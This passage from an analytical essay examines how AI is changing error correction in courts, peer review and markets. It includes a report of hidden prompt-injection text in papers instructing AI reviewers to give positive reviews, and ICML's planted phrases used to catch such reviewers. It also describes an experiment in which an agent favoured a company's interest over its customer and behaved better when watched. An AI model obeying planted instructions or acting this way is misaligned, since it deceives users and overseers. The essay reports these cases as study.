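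This creates more work for the courts. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers were generating 158 per cent more docket entries (the motions, responses and orders recorded in a case) per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. There were more of these cases, and each one produced 38 per cent more entries. Entries also rose by 23 per cent in cases with lawyers, so litigants may respond to cheaper documents partly by filing more of them, and total costs may fall less than the builder's did.

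Cases still took no longer to finish, so the courts have coped so far. But judges who spend time on hopeless motions have less time for cases that might show a rule to be wrong, and Congress has added few federal judges since 1990. Defendants also pay legal costs, including those who did nothing wrong. Employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 49 per cent in 2025, according to figures from a law firm for employers reported in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026).

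### Invented precedents

AI models sometimes cite cases that don't exist. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting invented cases from ChatGPT, and judges elsewhere have since imposed larger penalties. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Some of the growth may reflect judges checking more carefully.

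Specialised legal research tools also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which leading tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Newer tools may do better.

An invented case can do more harm in a common law system than an ordinary mistake, because a judge who thinks it is real may follow it. This happened in a Georgia divorce case, where the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two invented cases and the judge signed it. In 2025 an appeals court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, but only because the wife had appealed.

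Still, citing a nonexistent case is one of the easier errors to fix. A program can look up whether a case exists, and Charlotin has built one that checks references. It is harder to catch a brief that misdescribes a real case, or an argument that seems sound but leaves out the most important fact.

### Programs that help to decide

Courts and arbitrators have also begun to use AI on the deciding side. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties that need no hearing. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). As American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains, a case goes through these steps:

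1. Each side submits its arguments and evidence, and checks the AI's summary of them.
2. The AI sets out the main issues and a timeline, and the parties can comment.
3. The AI analyses the issues and drafts a decision, which the parties don't see.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes whatever needs changing and issues the final decision.

The association advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. These figures are hard to assess because the system had not produced any awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). One reason for the lack of awards is that both sides have to agree to use the system.

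The human arbitrator at step 4 is a safeguard only if she is willing to reject a well-written AI draft, and the parties can't see how much of the draft she changed. A Canadian decision has already set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award has no obvious mistakes.

Surveys suggest that most American federal judges have also used AI in some way, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* One appeals judge asked a model whether installing a trampoline in the ground counted as landscaping under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case. Other judges are wary, and in February 2026 an appeals court repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (quoted in The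 Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026).

### A model that follows the rules

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a test that 31 American federal judges had already taken. The test was an imaginary appeal in a war crimes case, with four versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent.

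The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like the judges, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) suggest that experienced judges depart from rules because good judging requires it. The suggestion appears in a summary that they had Claude write and then lightly edited. Their experiment can't establish the claim, because a defendant's appealing life story may be a poor reason to overturn a conviction, in which case the model and the students gave the better answers. The experiment also covered only one unusual case and a model from 2024.

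In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner described a later experiment in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges. Models learn from published opinions, which give what he calls the "official story" of a decision and may omit the judge's real reasons.

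### Can a decider trained on old cases change a rule?

An AI model asked in 1929 to predict Donoghue's chances would have cited the mouse case and said she would probably lose. That would have been a good prediction, since she won by only one vote in the highest court. An AI arbitrator trained on the decisions of the time would probably have ruled against her too. Old decisions also preserve their judges' prejudices, such as those Hayek saw in the law on tenants.

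But human judges follow precedent most of the time too, and lower courts have to. A model's training data includes cases in which judges overturned a rule and explained why. A model could learn from these cases to recognise when a rule has stopped working, and it could read every later case to see what harm the rule has done. GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy is weak evidence about whether a model can do this, because feeling sorry for a defendant is different from recognising that a rule is bad.

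A model's consistency may be a greater obstacle. Disagreement between American appeals courts over how to interpret a law is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case. If all courts relied on the same model, they might all make the same mistake, and no disagreement would reveal it.

A strict judge can make a bad rule easier to see. A kind judge may find an excuse to spare one sympathetic tenant and leave the rule in place for everyone else. If an AI applied the rule to every tenant, the harm would be obvious and the legislature might change the rule, though tenants would suffer in the meantime.

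AI could also affect which challenges reach a judge. Donoghue claimed £500. If she had a 5 per cent chance of winning, her claim had an expected value of £25, far less than an appeal to the House of Lords would normally have cost. She could appeal because the Lords let her proceed as a pauper. Cheap AI drafting would make more unlikely claims like hers affordable. However, an AI assistant might steer a client towards claims that courts already recognise, and leave out a strange detail that could have led to a new rule. Shah and Levy plan to study whether lawsuits are becoming more alike as people use the same tools.

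### Decisions that nobody else can use

A private settlement ends a dispute without changing the law. Most arbitration does the same, because arbitrators' awards are usually confidential and bind only the parties. eBay's system resolves 60 million disputes a year without creating any precedents. Vos has cited that figure as evidence that many people like quick online decisions (Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*).

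The builder and his customer have little reason to care about this. Suppose they disagree about an unclear clause in a standard contract that thousands of others have signed. A public ruling would tell all of them what the clause means, but the settlement condition doesn't count that benefit. When AI prediction leads the two to settle, they avoid $10,000 in costs between them. Anyone else who disputes the clause has to argue about it again, and the company that wrote it has less reason to make it clearer.

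The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator may create a private substitute for precedent. Training on past awards could teach it how arbitrators usually read a given clause, and the association also offers a simulator that a party can use before anyone files a claim to see how an arbitrator might decide. This private precedent would help the parties who use it. But because the awards are confidential, newspapers couldn't criticise patterns in them, and legislatures couldn't repeal the resulting rules without knowing they existed.

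An online tribunal can publish its decisions, as British Columbia's does, which is how Moffatt's small claim became known abroad. Private arbitration matters more for the law when it replaces court cases that would have produced rulings than when it handles disputes that would have settled anyway or that nobody would have brought. The American Arbitration Association expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Many public rulings in those areas have come from individuals suing companies.

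### The case for cheaper and more consistent decisions

Most people with a legal dispute want to get their deposit back or their invoice paid, not to change the law. Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, writes that the main weakness he found in English civil courts in 2016 was very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims. Lawyers cost too much for the sums involved, and the loser may have to pay the other side's lawyers as well. A tenant who can't afford to sue gets nothing, and her landlord has no reason to behave better next time.

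Slow courts can have the same effect. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One received an AI assistant and training in using it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

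The judges still made the decisions, and used the assistant mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved an estimated 6.3 per cent more cases. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the extra speed did not produce worse decisions, although some people may accept a bad decision because they can't afford to appeal. Specific training led judges to use the assistant four times as much as the general course did.

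Consistency also has value of its own. If two tenants with the same facts get different results because they came before different judges, at least one of them has suffered an injustice. Other tenants and landlords also find it harder to know what the law requires, so they have more to disagree about.

Vos expects programs to decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"*. But he wants people to keep the final say in decisions that affect lives, and doubts that a machine could be the independent and impartial tribunal that European human rights law requires.

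If litigants could appeal from the AI program to a human judge, routine cases could move quickly and judges would still have a chance to change the rules. But judges would see only the cases that losers chose to appeal. An AI assistant that considers only the money will usually advise the loser to accept the result, so some appeals would depend on a loser who thinks the rule is wrong and is willing to spend more than she can expect to win.

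## Does science still correct itself when AI writes, reviews and replicates papers?

Science might seem to depend on people less than markets, elections and courts do, because it has a source of correction outside anyone's judgment. A court appeal replaces one person's judgment with another's, but a drug that doesn't work leaves patients ill no matter what experts thought of the research.

But people still have to decide what to test and how to interpret the result. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos sent from CERN in Switzerland, and they seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, which Einstein's theory of relativity rules out. Most physicists suspected the measurement, and the team eventually found a badly connected fibre-optic cable. The data alone could not show whether relativity or the equipment was wrong. People had decided that the speed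 of neutrinos was worth measuring, that this result needed checking, and that a century-old theory deserved more trust than a new timing system. AI could make all of these decisions without changing when the neutrinos arrive.

### How well correction worked before AI

Most papers go through peer review, in which a journal or conference asks a few researchers in the field to look for faults and recommend whether to publish. The verdict depends heavily on who those researchers are. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees judge about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers also miss errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026)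 cites an experiment in which only 1 of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that the experimenters had planted.

After publication, other researchers can try to replicate a study by repeating it with new data. Several large projects have done this for batches of published findings:

| Field | What the project repeated | Held up, % |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 97 significant findings | 36 |
| Laboratory economics (2016) | 18 experiments | 61 |
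| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 experiments | 62 |
| Cancer biology (2021) | Effects in 50 experiments | 46 |

The projects used different tests of success, and a replication can go wrong, so these figures don't show what share of findings are false. The cancer researchers planned to repeat 193 experiments but managed only 50, partly because the published papers left out details they needed.

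A journal can also retract a paper, which means declaring it unreliable. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, but over 8,000 came from one publisher, Hindawi, which had accepted fraudulent papers in bulk. Most failed replications never lead to a retraction. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found that papers that failed to replicate received more citations than those that replicated. Only 12 per cent of citations after a failed replication acknowledged the failure, and researchers who ignored it suffered no obvious consequence.

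### More papers than anyone can read

ICLR, another machine learning conference, received about 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. These figures come from *Explaining the New Policies*, in which the organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, explain how they plan to deal with AI.

AI is probably not the only cause, since the field was growing anyway. But Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) estimated that researchers posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a site for papers not yet reviewed, once they began using language models. Complicated prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but with a worse chance in papers written with it. Editors who used polished writing as a quick sign of quality can no longer rely on it, just as a company learns less from each complaint when complaining no longer takes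 an hour.

NeurIPS (2026) used the AI detector Pangram to flag 273 of 969 submissions, or 28 per cent, to its track for position papers, which argue for a view. It now asks those who submitted the flagged papers for records showing how they used AI. A paper can be largely AI-written and still be right, so the figure is weak evidence about quality.

Other evidence is more worrying. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 papers on arXiv that have blanks where results should be, or notes saying the results are placeholders. One note reads that the values "must be replaced by measured results before submission". Shah points out that this doesn't prove that AI wrote the papers or that anyone meant to deceive. Thirty papers is also a very small number, but it includes only papers where the blanks or notes were left in, and readers can't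 tell invented results from real ones just by looking at a table without such a note.

Conference organisers have started to limit how many papers authors can submit. ICLR now allows at most 20 per author, and only one from an author who has never published at a major conference in the field. arXiv enforces a one-strike rule on AI hallucinations, according to CERN Courier.

### Reviewers who use AI

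Reviewers use AI too. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an estimate that 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written and that more than half involved some use of AI.

ICML, a third machine learning conference, ran a randomised trial in 2026 to test whether rules about AI make a difference. It banned some reviewers from using AI and allowed others to use it to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. The AI detector Pangram classified 48 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 per cent under the looser rule. Such detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI writing, but in an anonymous survey 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted to breaking it.

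The two groups gave the same papers almost identical scores, with an average difference of 0.002 on a six-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). This result is reassuring about the rules but is weaker evidence about the effect of AI, because the rules changed the share of human-written reviews by only 13 percentage points. If scores in AI-written reviews were half a point higher than in human-written ones, the groups would have differed by about 0.06, which is within the interval.

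Some researchers have tried to exploit AI reviewers. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions, for example in white letters, for AI models to give only positive reviews. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) suggests that the problem persists.

ICML's organisers used the same trick to catch reviewers. In each paper covered by the ban, they hid an instruction telling any AI model that read it to include two phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so a human reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. The conference caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 of their submissions. The check flagged only about 1.5 per cent of the reviews written under the ban. A reviewer could avoid detection by rewriting the AI's text or by asking an AI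 model about the paper without uploading it.

### Are AI reviews better?

An undisclosed AI review is dishonest, but it may still be a good review. AAAI, a large AI conference, tested this openly by adding one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in its main 2026 competition. The system worked in stages:

1. It examined the paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and importance separately.
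2. It ran code to check calculations and searched the web for earlier work.
3. It combined its findings into a draft, criticised the draft and revised it.
4. Another check looked for problems such as revealing who the authors were, and a person inspected what it found.

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe AI reviews that took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper. Authors and committee members rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews also contained more technical errors of their own and focused more on minor points. About half of the committee members who responded said the AI had missed something that a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper.

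Surveys measure only what people think of a review, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, important and backed by evidence, compared with 48 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the best humans, often because they lacked information about the conventions of a small field.

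Newer models seem to have overcome part of that weakness. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews of 124 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 and well-paid human experts. The AI reviews did better on every measure and made incorrect claims about a third as often. An AI model from another company did most of the judging, but former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred the AI reviews. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

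This is strong evidence that finding errors in papers does not require a human, but weaker evidence that AI should do all the reviewing, because one excellent reviewer can still be a poor replacement for many different ones.

### When the author and the reviewer use the same model

In the study of *Nature* papers, the criticisms of two different AI reviewers overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for two humans. Some of that overlap is good, since two competent reviewers should notice the same serious flaw. But a second AI reviewer adds fewer new criticisms than a second human does, and the flaws that both AIs miss matter more.

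Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in ten AI models acting as judges. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. With *n* = 10 and *r* = 0.21, the ten judges count as about 3.5 independent ones. A hundred would count as only about 4.6, and no number of judges would reach 5. The most accurate models, including those from different companies, shared even more of their errors.

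*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures probably overstate the models' lack of independence, because even independent forecasters tend to be wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens.

When authors check their papers with AI before submission, a reviewer who uses the same model may catch few of the errors that remain. Suppose a batch of papers contains 100 errors, and the authors' model finds 80 of them. A reviewer with an unrelated but equally good model would find 16 of the remaining 20. A reviewer with the same model might find almost none, because those 20 are the ones it tends to miss. A model doesn't find exactly the same errors each time, so the number it finds on the second check would fall somewhere between none and 16.

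Human reviewers share blind spots too. Harlen Bretz's fellow geologists rejected his flood theory because they had all learned the same assumption. But a graduate student or someone from a neighbouring field may not have learned it, whereas every copy of a model has had the same training. Conferences could reduce the problem by assigning different models to different papers and keeping some human reviewers, as AAAI did.

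### Checking old papers

AI reduces the work of checking papers as well as writing them. The simplest check is to rerun a study's code on its data. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues at Princeton published CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can do this. The best agent at the time completed 21 per cent of the hardest tasks. By December 2025 an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 95 per cent, and the researchers declared the test solved.

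Reproducing a paper's numbers doesn't show that its analysis made sense. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2025) had 288 researchers in 103 teams check published social science. Teams without AI found more major errors than teams that used ChatGPT to help, and far more than teams that left most of the work to it. The models in that experiment are now very old, and the AI reviews of 2026 suggest that current models would do much better.

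Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2025) used a newer model to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated figure. The model found an average of 3.8 per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025. Experts checked 316 of these and confirmed 263, most of which were minor.

Authors can also use AI to fix errors before anyone else sees their papers, and Google has offered them its Paper Assistant Tool at several conferences. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of ICML authors in which 35 per cent of respondents with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Google staff helped to write this announcement, and pleased authors may have been more likely to respond. Even so, many of these gaps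 would probably have got past human reviewers.

These checks could correct many errors that used to go unnoticed because people rarely build careers on rerunning other people's code. But they can't detect made-up data that is consistent. For that, a person or machine has to collect new data by growing the cells again or recruiting more patients, which remains slow and expensive even if AI plans the work. Funders also have to decide which of millions of papers to test this way, and journals have to retract the ones that fail.

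### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics can do without most human checking because computers can check formal proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pyramid of oranges. After years of work, a panel of twelve reviewers said they were 99 per cent certain the proof was right. Hales wasn't satisfied, and in 2014 he and his colleagues finished a version that a computer could check completely.

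Checking a proof in a language such as Lean works like this:

1. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and every step of the proof in the formal language.
2. A small program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.
3. If a step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof.
4. Someone compares the formal theorem with what the paper says it proves.

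The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor, a student or a machine wrote it. It doesn't need independent reviewers, because it rejects a wrong step no matter how many AI models accept it. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for people to study closely, and they can run the proof through a second checker.

Step 4 still requires judgment. Suppose the claim in a paper is that every network of a certain kind has a short route between any two points, but the formal definition of that kind is so strict that no network meets it. The kernel would accept the proof, because there can be no counterexample if no such network exists. But reading one definition is much easier than reading 300 pages of proof, and an AI model could do most of the work of checking the definition too.

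No proof checker can verify a psychology experiment or a history of the French Revolution. A program can check the statistics, but not whether the participants understood the question or the archive was complete. In these fields, AI increases the number of plausible papers without providing a way to reject bad ones as reliably as a proof checker rejects invalid proofs.

### Is a correct answer enough?

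The kernel would also accept any number of true theorems that nobody cares about. Mathematicians have to choose what counts as progress, just as the builders of program markets had to choose a reward. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought success in mathematics meant helping people "to understand and think more clearly". By that standard, mathematicians still have work to do on a correct proof that nobody understands.

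Hullman also describes a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao. An AI system produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness, and the treatment passes a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a dying patient would gladly take it. They are right about the patient, and doctors have often prescribed treatments before anyone knew how they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain.

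Understanding matters more when someone wants to adapt a result or work out why it has failed. Campante (2026) argues in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that people need to understand knowledge to use it, so experts who can work out what AI has done may become more valuable. That argument is weaker if AI can also adapt the results or explain them to non-experts.

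*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes giving people credit only for what standard AI tools could not have done, such as choosing the problem or creating a new concept. This would reward human contributions, but the credit for a piece of work would shrink as models improved. The proposal also would not affect whether a theorem was true.

### What the STOC video protects

The 2027 edition of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, shows what might happen in a field when correct papers become easy to produce. Its committee says AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The conference had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and its public list shows 1,665.

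STOC requires every author to be human, and nobody may submit more than five papers. Authors must give their names, post their papers publicly and disclose any substantial use of AI. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let them use AI to prepare the slides, but an author has to appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

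The video does little to ensure that a paper is correct. The written paper has to contain every proof, and someone can explain a false proof well. A reviewer looking for mistakes would do better to use an AI model than to watch the video, and STOC allows this if the reviewer still makes the judgment.

A talk does protect the conference as a place where people learn from one another. The committee worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers or say what to work on next. A talk also restores some of the effort that AI has removed, because someone who generated five papers in a weekend has to learn enough to talk about each for 20 minutes. An author who uses AI to learn her paper hasn't cheated, because by the end she understands it.

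A recorded talk is still a weak test, since an author can rehearse a script. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervised exam with questions that AI generates from the paper. In a trial with 31 researchers, a randomly chosen score on a paper the participant had written would beat a randomly chosen score on one they hadn't about 90 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.90). It would be harder to distinguish a real author from someone who had spent a week studying an AI-written paper.

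Putting names on papers gives authors a stake, because a bad paper can damage their reputation. It also affects whom reviewers believe. In *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, Saunders (2026) expects people to rely on names and records where checking is impractical. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) showed how unfair that can be by sending reviewers a paper that Vernon Smith, the Nobel laureate who ran the double auction experiments, had written with a little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only the co-author's name, 65 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 23 per cent of those who saw only Smith's.

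STOC might therefore reject a correct and important proof because its unknown author can't explain it well. The mistake could still be corrected, because every submission has to be on arXiv before the deadline. Anyone can read the proof there and build on it, and someone who understands it could explain it to others.

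## How could human choices remain the source of the signal?

STOC's video rule makes authors show that they understand their papers, even if AI wrote and checked the proofs. Other proposals would keep people involved in markets, politics and law. They protect different parts of what people contribute, and all have drawbacks.

| Proposal | What it mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves important transactions | Standard of success, stake | Time and delay |
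| People set, inspect and override an agent's goals | Local knowledge, standard | Effort, and telling a company a lot about oneself |
| Companies that supply agents owe users loyalty | Standard | Fewer free agents |
| Proof that a vote, comment or review comes from a person | Standard, by counting each person once | Privacy, and excluding people without proof |
| Intermediaries pay suppliers by results for users | Local knowledge, standard | Measuring the results |
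| Limits and taxes on AI | Standard, by preserving people's spending power and authority | Lost output |

### Approving important transactions

A household might let its agent buy anything under £100 but insist on approving larger purchases. Someone then looks at a sofa before paying for it, so her taste and her money both influence the decision. The limit should also cover the weekly total, because an agent could split a £300 order into four smaller ones.

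This works when important decisions are rare and easy to judge. It is much harder for an organisation whose agents make thousands of decisions a day. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain the difficulty with two formulas:

Cost to automate = *H* / [*K* × (*A* + *P*)]

Cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *H* is the complexity of the task, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is a firm's private data. In the second formula, *w* is the checker's pay, *t* is how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right, and *S* is the checker's experience.

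If AI does a task for £8 and computing power doubles three times, the cost falls to £1. But a human check that cost £20 still costs £20. A firm that thinks a check is worth only £15 will leave the work unchecked, and at £1 a task it will probably do a lot more unchecked work. More experienced checkers may not help. Someone with twice the experience needs half the time, but if she earns three times as much, each check costs 50 per cent more.

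Catalini and his co-authors also expect a shortage of experienced checkers, because people learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts. They cite research that found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The paper's conclusion that human checking stays expensive is partly true by definition. Its model counts a check, such as testing whether code runs, as execution once a program can do it, so people are always left with the hard checks. Computer-checked proofs show that some kinds of checking can become very cheap.

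### What one reviewer can catch

Suppose a supermarket chain's agents place 10,000 orders a day. A reviewer who spends 5 minutes on each order and works 6 hours a day can examine 72, so the chain would need 139 reviewers to examine them all.

One reviewer could examine a random sample instead. If a fraction *f* of the orders are bad, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one bad order is about

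*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of orders are bad, she has about a 52 per cent chance of finding at least one in a day, and a 97 per cent chance within five days. That may be enough to reveal a common fault, which the chain can then fix for every order. But she stops, on average, fewer than one of the 100 bad orders placed each day.

Sampling usually misses rare disasters. If one order a day is fraudulent, she will take about 139 days on average to find one. She would do better to examine all the largest orders and use the rest of her time for a random sample.

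AI could help by choosing which orders she examines. But Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the agent's blind spots, in which case some errors would never reach her. She should therefore spend part of the day examining orders picked at random.

### Approval without examination

These figures assume that the reviewer really examines each order. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by a program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. At 1.2 seconds per order, the supermarket's reviewer could approve all 10,000 orders in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

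Human oversight does not ensure independent judgment, because people can also look carefully and still defer to the machine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the supplied rating was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

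Reviewers who overrule the machine may make decisions worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. More generally, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

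This is good evidence against requiring a person to approve every decision. But in all these studies, the researchers could say what a good result was. A test can predict how long applicants will stay, but the firm has to decide whether it wants people who stay. People can probably contribute more by setting an agent's goals and reporting how things turned out than by approving each step.

### Setting and overriding an agent's goals

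The owners of the thermostats that bid for electricity already set goals this way, but goals for shopping or health involve more than a temperature and a price. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that keep an explicit record of what their users value, which users can inspect and dispute. If someone asks for help with healthy living, the agent would find out whether she wants to enjoy being active or to improve her blood test results. It should also distinguish lasting values from impulses, so that it doesn't take an evening of scrolling as proof that she wants more of it.

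One study tested a way for many people to set a shared assistant's goals. AI interviewers asked participants what they would pay attention to in a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own considerations did not win. This is encouraging evidence that people would see the process as legitimate, but it doesn't show that an assistant would follow the result.

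An accurate list of goals may not control what an agent does. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares training an AI with writing a contract. Neither can cover every situation, so nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising. A user who reads "prefers durable furniture" on a settings page can't tell how much that affects the agent's choices. She could learn more by changing the setting and seeing whether the agent suggests a different sofa.

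An agent that separates a person's values from her impulses needs a theory of which is which. If it decides that she doesn't really want the crisps she buys late at night, it has overruled her, so she needs to be able to buy them anyway.

### A duty of loyalty

A user's instructions may also conflict with those of the company behind the agent. *From Social Brains to Agent Societies* describes an experiment in which an agent with the values of a simulated oil company had to choose a car for a customer who wanted an electric one. It chose a petrol Porsche and argued that this would benefit the wider economy. The agent was more likely to choose an electric car when the customer would see its explanation.

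The law could require the company that supplies an agent to put the user's interests first, as it requires of trustees and some financial advisers. If the company had to pay damages for breaking this duty, it would have a financial reason to make the agent choose well.

Some evidence suggests that such duties work. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi (2019) compared sales of American annuities under different state laws and found that a duty to act in the client's interest raised risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points. Britain went further at the end of 2012 and banned commissions on most investment advice. Advisers had to charge fees instead, and some stopped serving people with small savings. A similar ban for shopping agents might end free ones funded by commissions.

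Disloyalty may be hard to prove, because an agent can almost always give a plausible reason for choosing one product over another. A regulator would do better to test thousands of purchases for a pattern than to read the agent's explanations, especially if agents behave better when they expect their explanations to be read. Loyalty also wouldn't help someone whose agent sincerely tries to sell her bike for a good price and fails.

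### Proof that a person is behind it

Votes, comments and reviews need a different safeguard, because one person with many agents can look like many people. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential. The holder could use it to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are, and websites could not combine their records to trace them.

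A regulator could then tell whether 20,000 comments came from 20,000 people or from 12. Catalini and colleagues expect online platforms to compete on how much of their activity can be verified as real, because agents can inflate unverified activity at almost no cost.

But checking that each person has only one credential may require documents that some people lack, or a scan of the body. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises for this purpose. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there.

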